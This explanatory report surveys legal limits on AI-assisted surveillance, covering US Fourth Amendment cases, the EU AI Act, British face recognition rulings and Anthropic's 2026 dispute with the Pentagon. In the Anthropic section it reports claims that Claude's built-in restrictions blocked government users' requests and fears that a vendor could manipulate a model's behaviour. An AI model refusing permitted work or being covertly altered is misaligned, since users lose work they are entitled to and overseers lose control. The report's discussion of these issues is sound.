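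Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that this was a search but would have dropped the *Katz* test. He thought the records were Chatrie's own property, and so among his "effects", because Google called them "your" information in its terms and let him edit or delete them. This approach would protect a diary stored online, but it would probably do much less for people on a shop's security footage, which they don't own.

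Alito, who had supplied the argument about cost in *Jones*, dissented. He pointed out that the police had obtained two hours of data instead of months, that the circle centred on a public place, and that most account holders managed without Location History. He also asked why phone locations need a warrant when bank records, which can show a person's donations and medical visits, do not. Kagan does not make clear whether police now need a warrant for Amazon purchases or Google searches. This is the weakest point of her opinion, because AI can combine exactly these sorts of records into a profile.

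Alito also objected that the decision would change nothing for Chatrie. Courts usually admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant is later found defective. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) also predicts that Chatrie will lose under that rule. Google has stored Location History on users' devices since July 2025, so it can no longer answer geofence warrants. But many other apps still collect locations, and NC Criminal Law gives the Starbucks app as an example.

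Beyond the good-faith rule, the Fourth Amendment is more broadly limited because its main remedy is to keep evidence out of a criminal trial. That does not help a protest organiser whom the police track and visit but never charge.

### When is a geofence warrant valid?

The justices left this question to the Fourth Circuit. Chatrie's lawyers say the first step was a general warrant, because the police had no particular reason to suspect any of the 19 people. The government says it is enough that the police had good reason to think Google's records would help solve the robbery.

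Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled at least the second and third steps unconstitutional, because the police, not a judge, decided whose data to open. The police had first asked for more data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine users they settled on had travelled to or from places including homes, a school and a hospital.

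How much *Chatrie* matters in practice depends on whether a geofence warrant can be valid, and on what it must contain. If none can be valid, the Court has in effect banned the method, but if a judge may approve any request that names a time and a radius, police will need to do little more than complete the paperwork. Judges were evidently willing to sign these warrants, since Google received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Mississippi took the stricter view of a similar technique in August, ruling that "tower dumps", which list the phones that connected to a cell tower, are unconstitutional general warrants.

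### Equilibrium adjustment

Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, proposed in 2011 that when new technology shifts the balance of power between police and criminals, judges adjust Fourth Amendment rules to try to restore it. He calls this pattern equilibrium adjustment. Judges tighten the rules when a technology gives the police much more power than they had before, and loosen them when it mainly helps criminals.

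In 1925 the Supreme Court loosened the warrant rules for cars, letting officers with probable cause search one without a warrant because the driver could leave before they got one. In 2001 it tightened the rules by requiring a warrant to scan a house with a heat-sensing camera.

The tracking cases fit the theory well. The Court left the law unchanged in *Knotts*, where a beeper made following a car only somewhat easier, but it limited the use of GPS trackers and phone records, which made tracking vastly easier. Kagan didn't name the theory in *Chatrie*, but she came close to summarizing it when she quoted the 2001 decision's aim of preserving the degree of privacy that existed when the country adopted the amendment.

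Gorsuch asked why two hours of digital tracking should be a search when an officer may tail a suspect for two hours without a warrant. Kerr's theory suggests this is because, before digital tracking, police could not go back after a bank robbery and follow everyone who had been nearby.

The third-party doctrine fits this pattern less well, because the Court did not tighten the rules when banks and phone companies began keeping records on nearly everyone, which let the police learn far more than before. Kerr has defended the doctrine by arguing that a criminal who once had to walk to a meeting, where people might see him, can now phone instead, so giving the police access to the numbers he dials makes up for what they can no longer observe. That argument is reasonable for one suspect's calls, but not for a database of the whole country's calls.

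The theory has two practical weaknesses as a guide for future cases. Someone has to choose which balance to restore, and police powers were very different in 1791, 1950 and 2010. Adjustment is also slow. *Jones* came 29 years after *Knotts*, and the Court decided *Chatrie* seven years after the robbery, when Google had already abandoned the system at issue.

If judges apply the theory to AI, the adjustment should be large, because no police force has ever had enough people to watch all its footage.

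### License plate networks since Chatrie

In Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), Kerr wrote that there was good reason to expect *Chatrie* to trigger a rethinking of license plate readers. Trial judges have since split.

The first ruling he knew of, *United States v. Riley*, came from a federal court in California in September. Police investigating two kidnappings had searched the cameras of two cities and got four photographs of the suspect's car from each. The judge ruled that this was not a search, because nobody could reconstruct the man's complete movements from so few pictures.

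On 1 October Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma reached the opposite result in *United States v. Kyle*. A Tulsa County deputy had looked up Melisa Kyle's car in Flock's national database, mainly because it had a California plate, and got more than 50 sightings in several states over a month. He stopped and searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine, which Hill excluded from evidence. She accepted that the cameras record less than a phone does, but objected to a system that catalogues everyone's whereabouts and lets the police use the results for any purpose.

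Accounts differ on whether the deputy had seen Kyle commit a traffic offence before running the search. Smalley reports that the deputy had seen Kyle change lanes without signalling. According to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026), the deputy had seen no offence when he entered "traffic violation" as his reason for the search.

A day later, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit that challenged San Jose's cameras under the state constitution. In late November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning outright (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). He ruled that the cameras provide only snapshots of a car on a public road, and that a court may not speculate about what Flock will be able to do in the future.

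That last argument is hard to reconcile with the heat-camera case, where the Supreme Court said its rule had to take account of more advanced systems already in use or in development. The *Riley* judge's reliance on the small number of photographs is also hard to reconcile with Kagan's refusal to count hours. But the judges who side with the police have a good argument too, because Kagan stressed that people carry phones into homes and doctors' offices, whereas license plate readers cover only roads.

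The amount of data also differs. Marlow's average is nearly two scans a day per American, compared with 101 locations a day in *Carpenter* and about 720 a day in Google's records. If the test is whether police can reconstruct all of someone's movements, adding cameras alone could make a network unconstitutional, but nobody can say how many it would take.

Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argued in November that recent federal and state cases suggest the cameras are unconstitutional. That is a fair prediction from the reasoning in *Chatrie*, but Reason found that challenges had almost uniformly failed, and another has since failed in Alabama.

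Appeals courts will probably settle this question. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, heard a case in July and had not ruled by mid-September. In September, an appeals court in Chicago was also about to consider Illinois's cameras (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in*).

The Sixth Circuit has a case closer to AI search. Crocker (2026), in *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*, explains that police near Cleveland knew the make, model and color of a robber's car but not its plate, so they ran an open-ended search of two databases for anyone who fitted the description.

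In January a federal judge upheld the use of more than 170 cameras by the city of Norfolk, Virginia, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), which represents residents challenging the cameras. The residents are also appealing, and their case goes to the Fourth Circuit, which ruled against the Baltimore flights.

### Buying what the police would need a warrant to demand

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government needs a warrant for data it buys. Agencies believe they don't need one. A 1986 law generally stops phone and email companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, but it doesn't cover data brokers. Congress has considered bills to close this gap but has not enacted any.

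*Chatrie* can be read either way on whether police intrude on privacy when they buy location data. In her introduction, Kagan wrote that they do so when they "demand the information", which doesn't cover buying it. In her conclusion, she wrote that they do so when they "access" a user's location history, which does. The broader reading fits her argument better, since records of a person's trips to a psychiatrist reveal the same things whether or not the police paid for them. The agencies' best reply is that officers should be free to buy what any advertiser can, but officers, unlike advertisers, can arrest people.

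Even if the courts require a warrant for purchased location data, they might not require one for shopping and browsing records, which are more like the bank records that the Supreme Court left unprotected in 1976.

### Public footage and data already on file

*Kyle* concerned a month of one car's history, so it gives little protection against a system that checks each passing car or face against a list and then deletes the record. The Supreme Court said in 1973 that nobody can reasonably expect their face to be a mystery to the world, and its exception for security cameras in *Carpenter* still stands. A shop owner can also give the police footage voluntarily, since the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government.

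Amodei's view that the government could probably record every conversation in public is plausible because *Katz* does not protect what people knowingly expose to others, but it has been harder to defend since *Chatrie*. A microphone on every corner would produce a searchable record of what everyone had said, and a court could decide that this is more like Google's database than like a passer-by overhearing a conversation.

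The law is least settled on the analysis of data the government already holds, which is also where it matters most for AI. Courts have traditionally asked whether officials obtained information lawfully. If they did, rereading it or having software read all of it is not usually a new search. On that view, an agency with ten years of lawfully recorded footage could run a vision-language model on it without asking a judge. The Baltimore and Oklahoma rulings give courts a basis for limiting such analysis, because the judges in both cases treated looking through the archive as a search.

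A government might also argue that software does not conduct a search if it reports only crimes. The Supreme Court has ruled that a drug-sniffing dog does not conduct a search when it checks luggage or a lawfully stopped car, because it reveals only whether contraband is present. The comparison is weak, because an AI model has to interpret everything a camera records, and its operator can tell it to look for something else the next day.

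### Section 702

Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. A special court approves the general rules for up to a year at a time, but not the individual targets, who numbered nearly 270,000 in 2023. The Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners outside the country. But when a target writes to someone in the United States, the government gets that person's messages too, and officials may later search the collection for an American by name without a warrant.

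The FBI has misused these searches. According to a court opinion released in 2023, the FBI had looked for messages of 133 people arrested around the protests after George Floyd's murder, and of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. By the government's count, the FBI's searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024, after the bureau tightened its rules and Congress added restrictions.

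Appeals courts have upheld the collection itself, but the legal basis for searching the collected data for Americans is weaker. In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York held that these searches can raise a separate Fourth Amendment issue. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a trial judge in the same case found that warrantless searches had violated the amendment, but allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

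Most people who challenge surveillance never get a court to rule on whether it is constitutional. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages, which is hard to do when the surveillance is secret. In 1972 it dismissed a similar case over the Army's monitoring of protesters, ruling that a chilling effect alone did not entitle them to sue.

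Language models could make the existing rules less effective. These rules restrict searches that use a term identifying an American, such as a name or an email address. An analyst who asked a model to summarise everything in the collection about a protest might read many Americans' messages without typing anyone's name, and it is unclear whether the restrictions would apply.

Section 702 lapsed in June 2026. Collection continues under a certification from the surveillance court, because the law lets existing certifications run until they expire. As of early December, renewal remains in dispute, mainly over whether officials should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages.

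## What limits do Europe and Britain set?

In Europe, storing or analysing someone's personal data can count as interfering with their private life, even if they were in a public street, so the argument is usually about whether the state can justify it. American courts first ask whether officials have carried out a search. The two most important sets of rules in Europe are the EU's AI Act and the European Convention on Human Rights. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts particular uses of AI in the 27 member states. The Convention binds 46 countries, including Britain, and people can take their governments to its court in Strasbourg.

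### Faces in public places

Article 5 of the AI Act bans practices that the EU considers too harmful, including using AI to build or enlarge a face recognition database by untargeted scraping, which means copying pictures in bulk from the internet or security cameras. The obvious target is Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of faces from websites and lets police search them. The ban does not stop police from keeping mugshots or collecting pictures of a particular suspect.

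Article 5 also bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with exceptions. Such systems recognise people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, either at once or after a short delay. Police may use them only when strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
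- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder or rape, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

Each use needs an "express and specific authorisation" from a judge or an independent administrative authority, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*. In an emergency the police may start without one, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete the results. A country that wants to use the exceptions must first pass its own law, which may be stricter.

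These rules would prevent some of what British police do. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Checking compliance with such conditions is not one of the permitted purposes, so an EU police force would struggle to justify it.

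### Searching recordings afterwards

The rules are much weaker if police record a crowd and run face recognition on the footage the next day. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police searching recordings for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation within 48 hours, and the crime need not be serious. They need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" from objective facts linked to the offence. That exception covers perhaps the most common case, where a detective has a picture of an unknown thief and wants a name.

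Article 26 also forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a genuine threat of one or a missing person. But if a few people in a crowd of 50,000 break windows, that link exists, and the main protection for everyone else is the requirement that each search be strictly necessary for the investigation. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of surveillance news, lists a report that French police are using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters.

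Police may not make a decision that has adverse legal consequences for someone based on a match alone. This rule is meant to prevent wrongful arrests like those in the United States, though the Kentucky case shows that officers can ignore such a rule.

Which rules apply therefore depends on what counts as real-time. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Digital rights groups argued that the system was fast enough to count as real-time. If so, Article 5 would forbid this use, because going to a march is not one of the 16 crimes. If the system only searched recorded pictures, the weaker rules would apply.

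### Delays and enforcement

The rules in Article 26 are not yet in force. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems. The new date for biometrics is 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment left the existing surveillance bans in place and added bans on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

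The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Those reasons make sense for rules on how companies test their products, but police don't need a technical standard to ask a judge for permission. Until the end of 2027, searches of recorded footage come under a 2016 directive on police data. It allows biometric identification only when "strictly necessary" but does not itself require a judge's approval.

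The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, and since that August authorities have been able to punish violations, with fines for companies of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any action under the bans a year after they took effect, and describes the power to enforce them as scattered among many national bodies. Preuss's *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice* (2026) describes what it calls the first decision to apply the Act's guidance on authorising biometric identification, but does not name the court or the case.

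Data protection law has produced larger results on paper. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview about €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024. Britain's regulator fined it £7.5 million in 2022, which the company was still contesting in October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's arguments that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. The first argument matters because British data law applies to a foreign company with no business in Britain only if the company monitors people there.

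### The gap for national security

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. According to recital 24, as published by the German data protection firm DATUREX, an intelligence service can buy a product made for the police and use it without the Act applying. If the police use the same product to solve crimes, the Act applies to them.

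Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the Act's exclusion of national security contradicts earlier rulings of the EU's top court, and that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security in practice. A government watching for violence at a demonstration could plausibly claim either purpose. If it claimed national security, it would not need a judge's approval under Article 5, at least until somebody challenged that claim in court.

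It would still have to obey the Human Rights Convention, which has no such exclusion.

### How the Strasbourg court tests surveillance

Article 8 of the Convention protects private life. Once the European Court of Human Rights finds that a government has interfered with it, the government has to satisfy several requirements:

1. The interference must have a basis in law. People must be able to find that law and foresee roughly how officials will apply it, and it must protect them against arbitrary decisions.
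2. It must serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime.
3. It must be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it answers a pressing social need and is proportionate to it.

*Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021) began after the Snowden leaks, when campaign groups and journalists challenged the bulk interception of internet traffic by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that governments may intercept messages in bulk to discover unknown threats, but required "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must authorise the interception before it begins, an independent supervisor must oversee it, and people must be able to have it reviewed afterwards.

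Britain lost because its old law had three flaws: a minister approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts needed no prior internal approval for terms tied to a particular person, such as an email address. By then Parliament had replaced that law with one that also requires a senior judge to approve the warrants. The agencies had to accept more oversight but could continue intercepting in bulk.

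The court divided interception into stages and held that each intrudes more than the last. Copying messages and quickly discarding most of them is a fairly minor interference, and people need the most protection when an analyst examines information about a particular person. This approach made sense for an agency that filtered messages with search terms before anyone read them. But a language model can summarise and judge every message before a human sees any, which moves much of the examination into the stage the court treated as least intrusive. The court also said that automatic processing makes safeguards more important, so a future ruling could take account of this change.

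*Glukhin v Russia* (2023) concerned Nikolay Glukhin, who rode the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested protester. Police found pictures of this on Telegram, apparently used face recognition to identify him, and arrested him in the metro a week later, apparently with the help of live cameras. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles (then about €280) for failing to give notice of his demonstration.

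Glukhin could not prove that police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The Strasbourg court accepted that they had used it, since the government did not explicitly deny it and gave no other explanation for how police had identified him so quickly. The court strongly doubted that Russian law was clear enough, but decided the case on whether using face recognition was necessary. It found that using such an intrusive technology against Glukhin met no pressing social need, because his offence was minor and he had endangered nobody.

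The court objected to the purpose for which the Russian police used the technology, so better procedures would not have made that use lawful, though they might have done so for Britain's interception programme. The ruling against Russia would count heavily against any European government that put peaceful protesters on a watchlist. The police had also taken the pictures from a public channel, which an American court would probably not have considered a search.

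But the ruling did little to help Glukhin's fellow protesters. It came almost four years after his arrest, and by then Russia had left the Convention and was ignoring the court's judgments.

### Britain from Bridges to Thompson

British judges apply the same test under the Human Rights Act. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that South Wales Police had scanned his face while he was shopping in Cardiff in 2017 and protesting at an arms fair in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. It found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras, and that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

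But the judges did not find the scanning disproportionate, since it affected Bridges only slightly. Police could therefore comply with the ruling by writing better rules, and face recognition spread. The Met scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, according to Big Brother Watch. After the pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, the Met announced that it would add more in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, and Crow's Nest relays reports of permanent cameras on Oxford Street from December. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of face recognition vans in England and Wales.

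Mark Rowley, the head of the Met, defended the expansion, saying that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", quoted in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). The Home Office says crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the year before, but gives no figure for a comparison area.

In February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with young people affected by violence, to a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him for more than 20 minutes and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued. The Met then removed broad watchlist categories from its policy, such as "associates" of other people on the list, and later paid Thompson a settlement.

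On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed their challenge to the new policy. According to the court's *Press Summary* (2026), police may now use the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, or in places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. Senior officers must authorise each deployment and consider whether it will deter lawful protest. The judges found that these rules left individual officers far less discretion than those in the *Bridges* case.

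The main disagreement was about the hotspots. Big Brother Watch says its expert evidence showed that the definition covers the vast majority of London. The judges refused to admit the expert's reports, reasoning that a power can be broad and still lawful if clear criteria govern its use. This is a fair reading of the first part of the Strasbourg test, which is about arbitrary decisions. But a rule that allows cameras almost everywhere does little to limit mass surveillance, even if officers follow it carefully.

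The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, so the court did not decide whether the arrests justify scanning millions of people a year. Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute* criticises the judges for also refusing to consider how other forces might use the technology. Thompson is seeking to appeal.

The policy's legal status is a bigger weakness than its wording, because the Met wrote the policy and can change it without a vote in Parliament. A court could still review the new version.

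### The planned British law

In November 2026 the government announced that it would put police face recognition under a dedicated law. An independent watchdog would check compliance, and in extreme cases could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The software would have to pass independent tests for bias, and police would have to follow a statutory code of practice.

Under the proposed law, police could use face recognition only when they "believe wanted people could be present in an area". In central London that is true every day, so this condition alone would rule out very little. The announcement also does not mention a judge's approval for each use, which Article 5 of the EU's Act requires.

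William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards Parliament would write into the law and which it would leave to the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament when he wrote. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) say the police are "rushing ahead" without regulation.

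### Which kinds of analysis do the rules cover?

The EU's ban on real-time identification restricts analysis but lets cameras keep recording. European law goes further here than American law, which mostly governs how officials get information. But Europe's specific rules mainly cover faces and other bodily features, and AI can now analyse much more than that.

| What the software does | EU | Britain |
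|---|---|---|
| Matches faces live | banned with exceptions, and a judge or independent authority approves each use | allowed under police policies, with a law planned |
| Matches faces in recordings | authorisation from December 2027, with a wide exception | general law only |
| Searches recordings for "woman in a red coat" | general law only | general law only |
| Infers political opinions from faces or bodies | banned, with an exception for some police datasets | general law only |
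| Infers political opinions from messages or purchases | mostly general law | general law only |

"General law" here means data protection and human rights law, which apply to almost anything officials do with personal data, including data they already hold. A British or German police force would have to show that running a vision-language model over ten years of lawfully recorded footage was necessary and proportionate, and it would have to meet a stricter standard to infer people's political opinions. An American force might not have to justify the analysis to anyone.

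However, the police initially make this judgement themselves. The general law doesn't usually require a judge's approval beforehand, and people who never learn that software has examined them are unlikely to complain. The EU also bans some forms of social scoring and some predictions of who will commit a crime. These bans might stop a government from ranking citizens by loyalty, but they would not stop it from using a model to find out who was planning a lawful strike.

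Britain's new law could cover more of this. The government's consultation included "inferential" and object-recognition tools, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Home Office opened consultation on legal framework for law enforcement*. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, urged ministers to define the law's scope by what a tool does, such as identifying, monitoring or profiling people, whatever technology it uses. In its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises rules for biometrics, face recognition and "similar technologies".

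How ministers define that last phrase will matter a good deal, because Rowley also plans to use more AI to analyse security camera footage, according to SC Media. A search for a red coat uses no biometrics, so a narrow definition would leave it under the general law, even if it led police to the same woman.

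## Can AI companies refuse to take part?

An AI company can decline to sell its AI for surveillance, even where the surveillance would be legal. In 2026 Anthropic tried this with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War.

### From a contract clause to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing on emails between the two sides. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of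 Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Amodei argued about the two exclusions by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and they traded draft clauses until early March. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems. He also said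 he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose other suppliers and offered to help it switch. He also pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

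On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. The formal designation is dated 3 March. The next morning Michael was still sending Amodei contract language, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

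### Was the surveillance already illegal?

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", and that this was illegal anyway, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. Amodei replied that some mass surveillance is legal, because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

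The two sides probably meant different things by "mass surveillance." If it means tapping everyone's phones, Parnell was right that the law forbids it. If it includes having Claude build profiles of millions of people from purchased records, Amodei was right that no court or statute has clearly prohibited it.

If the Pentagon really considered all such surveillance illegal, Anthropic's clause would have barely restricted the Pentagon. So it either wanted to keep some use that Anthropic counted as surveillance or objected to a supplier having any say. There is evidence for both explanations. The New York Times reported that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models on bulk commercial data about Americans, which supports the first.

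The second rests largely on a declaration by Michael. He said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December meeting that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. An officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike this. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

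### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Both laws let the government exclude suppliers that might sabotage its systems. According to Lawfare, the only earlier publicly reported use of either law was in September 2025.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter a model, shut it down or see what users type after delivering it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. It was also discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, which made little sense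 if it believed the company was a saboteur. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear is easier to defend than the one about disabling Claude mid-operation, because Anthropic trains each new version and could train one to refuse certain tasks. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In the one such case that Lin discusses, though,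 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each version before using it.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The appeals judges thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, while Lin thought it had acted because of what Anthropic said publicly. Michael's memo supports both views. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms and again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court's view, because he offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted the term. But he also told other companies to stop all business with Anthropic, which Lin's finding of retaliation explains much better than a dispute over contract terms does.

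For other companies, the appeals court's reading of the law matters more than its view of the motive. The law covers suppliers that may "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control, which requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the ruling does support its concern that a company that openly writes a limit into its contract could now face the same label as one that hides a back door in its software.

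The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work, although Lin has ruled the wider boycott illegal. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

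### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Trump banned Anthropic. It published the main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that they protected the same two red lines better than Anthropic's contract had.

The first version allowed "all lawful purposes" and listed laws that the Pentagon would follow when handling private information. It also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities". This wording would allow monitoring under any constraint, however loose, and purchased records might not count as private information, because intelligence agencies treat them as publicly available. The clause therefore did little to prevent the kind of surveillance that worried Anthropic.

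After widespread criticism, OpenAI announced new language on 2 March. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about legal surveillance using AI.

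| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI, first version | OpenAI from 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they prohibit | mass surveillance of Americans | "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Purchased data | included, as Anthropic sees it | not mentioned | included by name |
| What the company can see or block | nothing once it delivers the model | OpenAI runs its own filters and has cleared staff involved | the same |

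The new wording is an improvement but still has gaps. The ban begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could read it as forbidding only what is already illegal. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for an analyst studying foreigners to collect Americans' records along the way. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled public statements that week raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

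OpenAI also says its contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance laws and policies, even if the government later weakens them. This isn't clear from the published clauses. They cite the current Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons by its date, but for surveillance they cite laws by the year Congress passed them and refer only to "applicable" directives. That could mean whichever directives apply at the time.

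OpenAI has a better case on enforcement. It keeps its models on its own cloud service, runs software that checks how people use them, and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it, whereas Anthropic's limit was only a promise by the customer. But this software would have trouble recognising surveillance. A request to summarise one person's movements looks much the same whether that person is a foreign spy or an American protester, and the text may not reveal where the data came from. Millions of such requests would be easier to notice.

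The ability to block a use is also what the Pentagon said it feared in Anthropic. Under the appeals court's reading of the law, OpenAI's filters could make it a supply chain risk more easily than Anthropic's unenforceable promise could make Anthropic one, if the Pentagon decided that the filters blocked too much.

In May the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies, but not with Anthropic. Hegseth's January order calls for "any lawful use" language in their contracts too. OpenAI says it had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, but that doesn't show whether the others requested or received them.

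### What refusal can achieve

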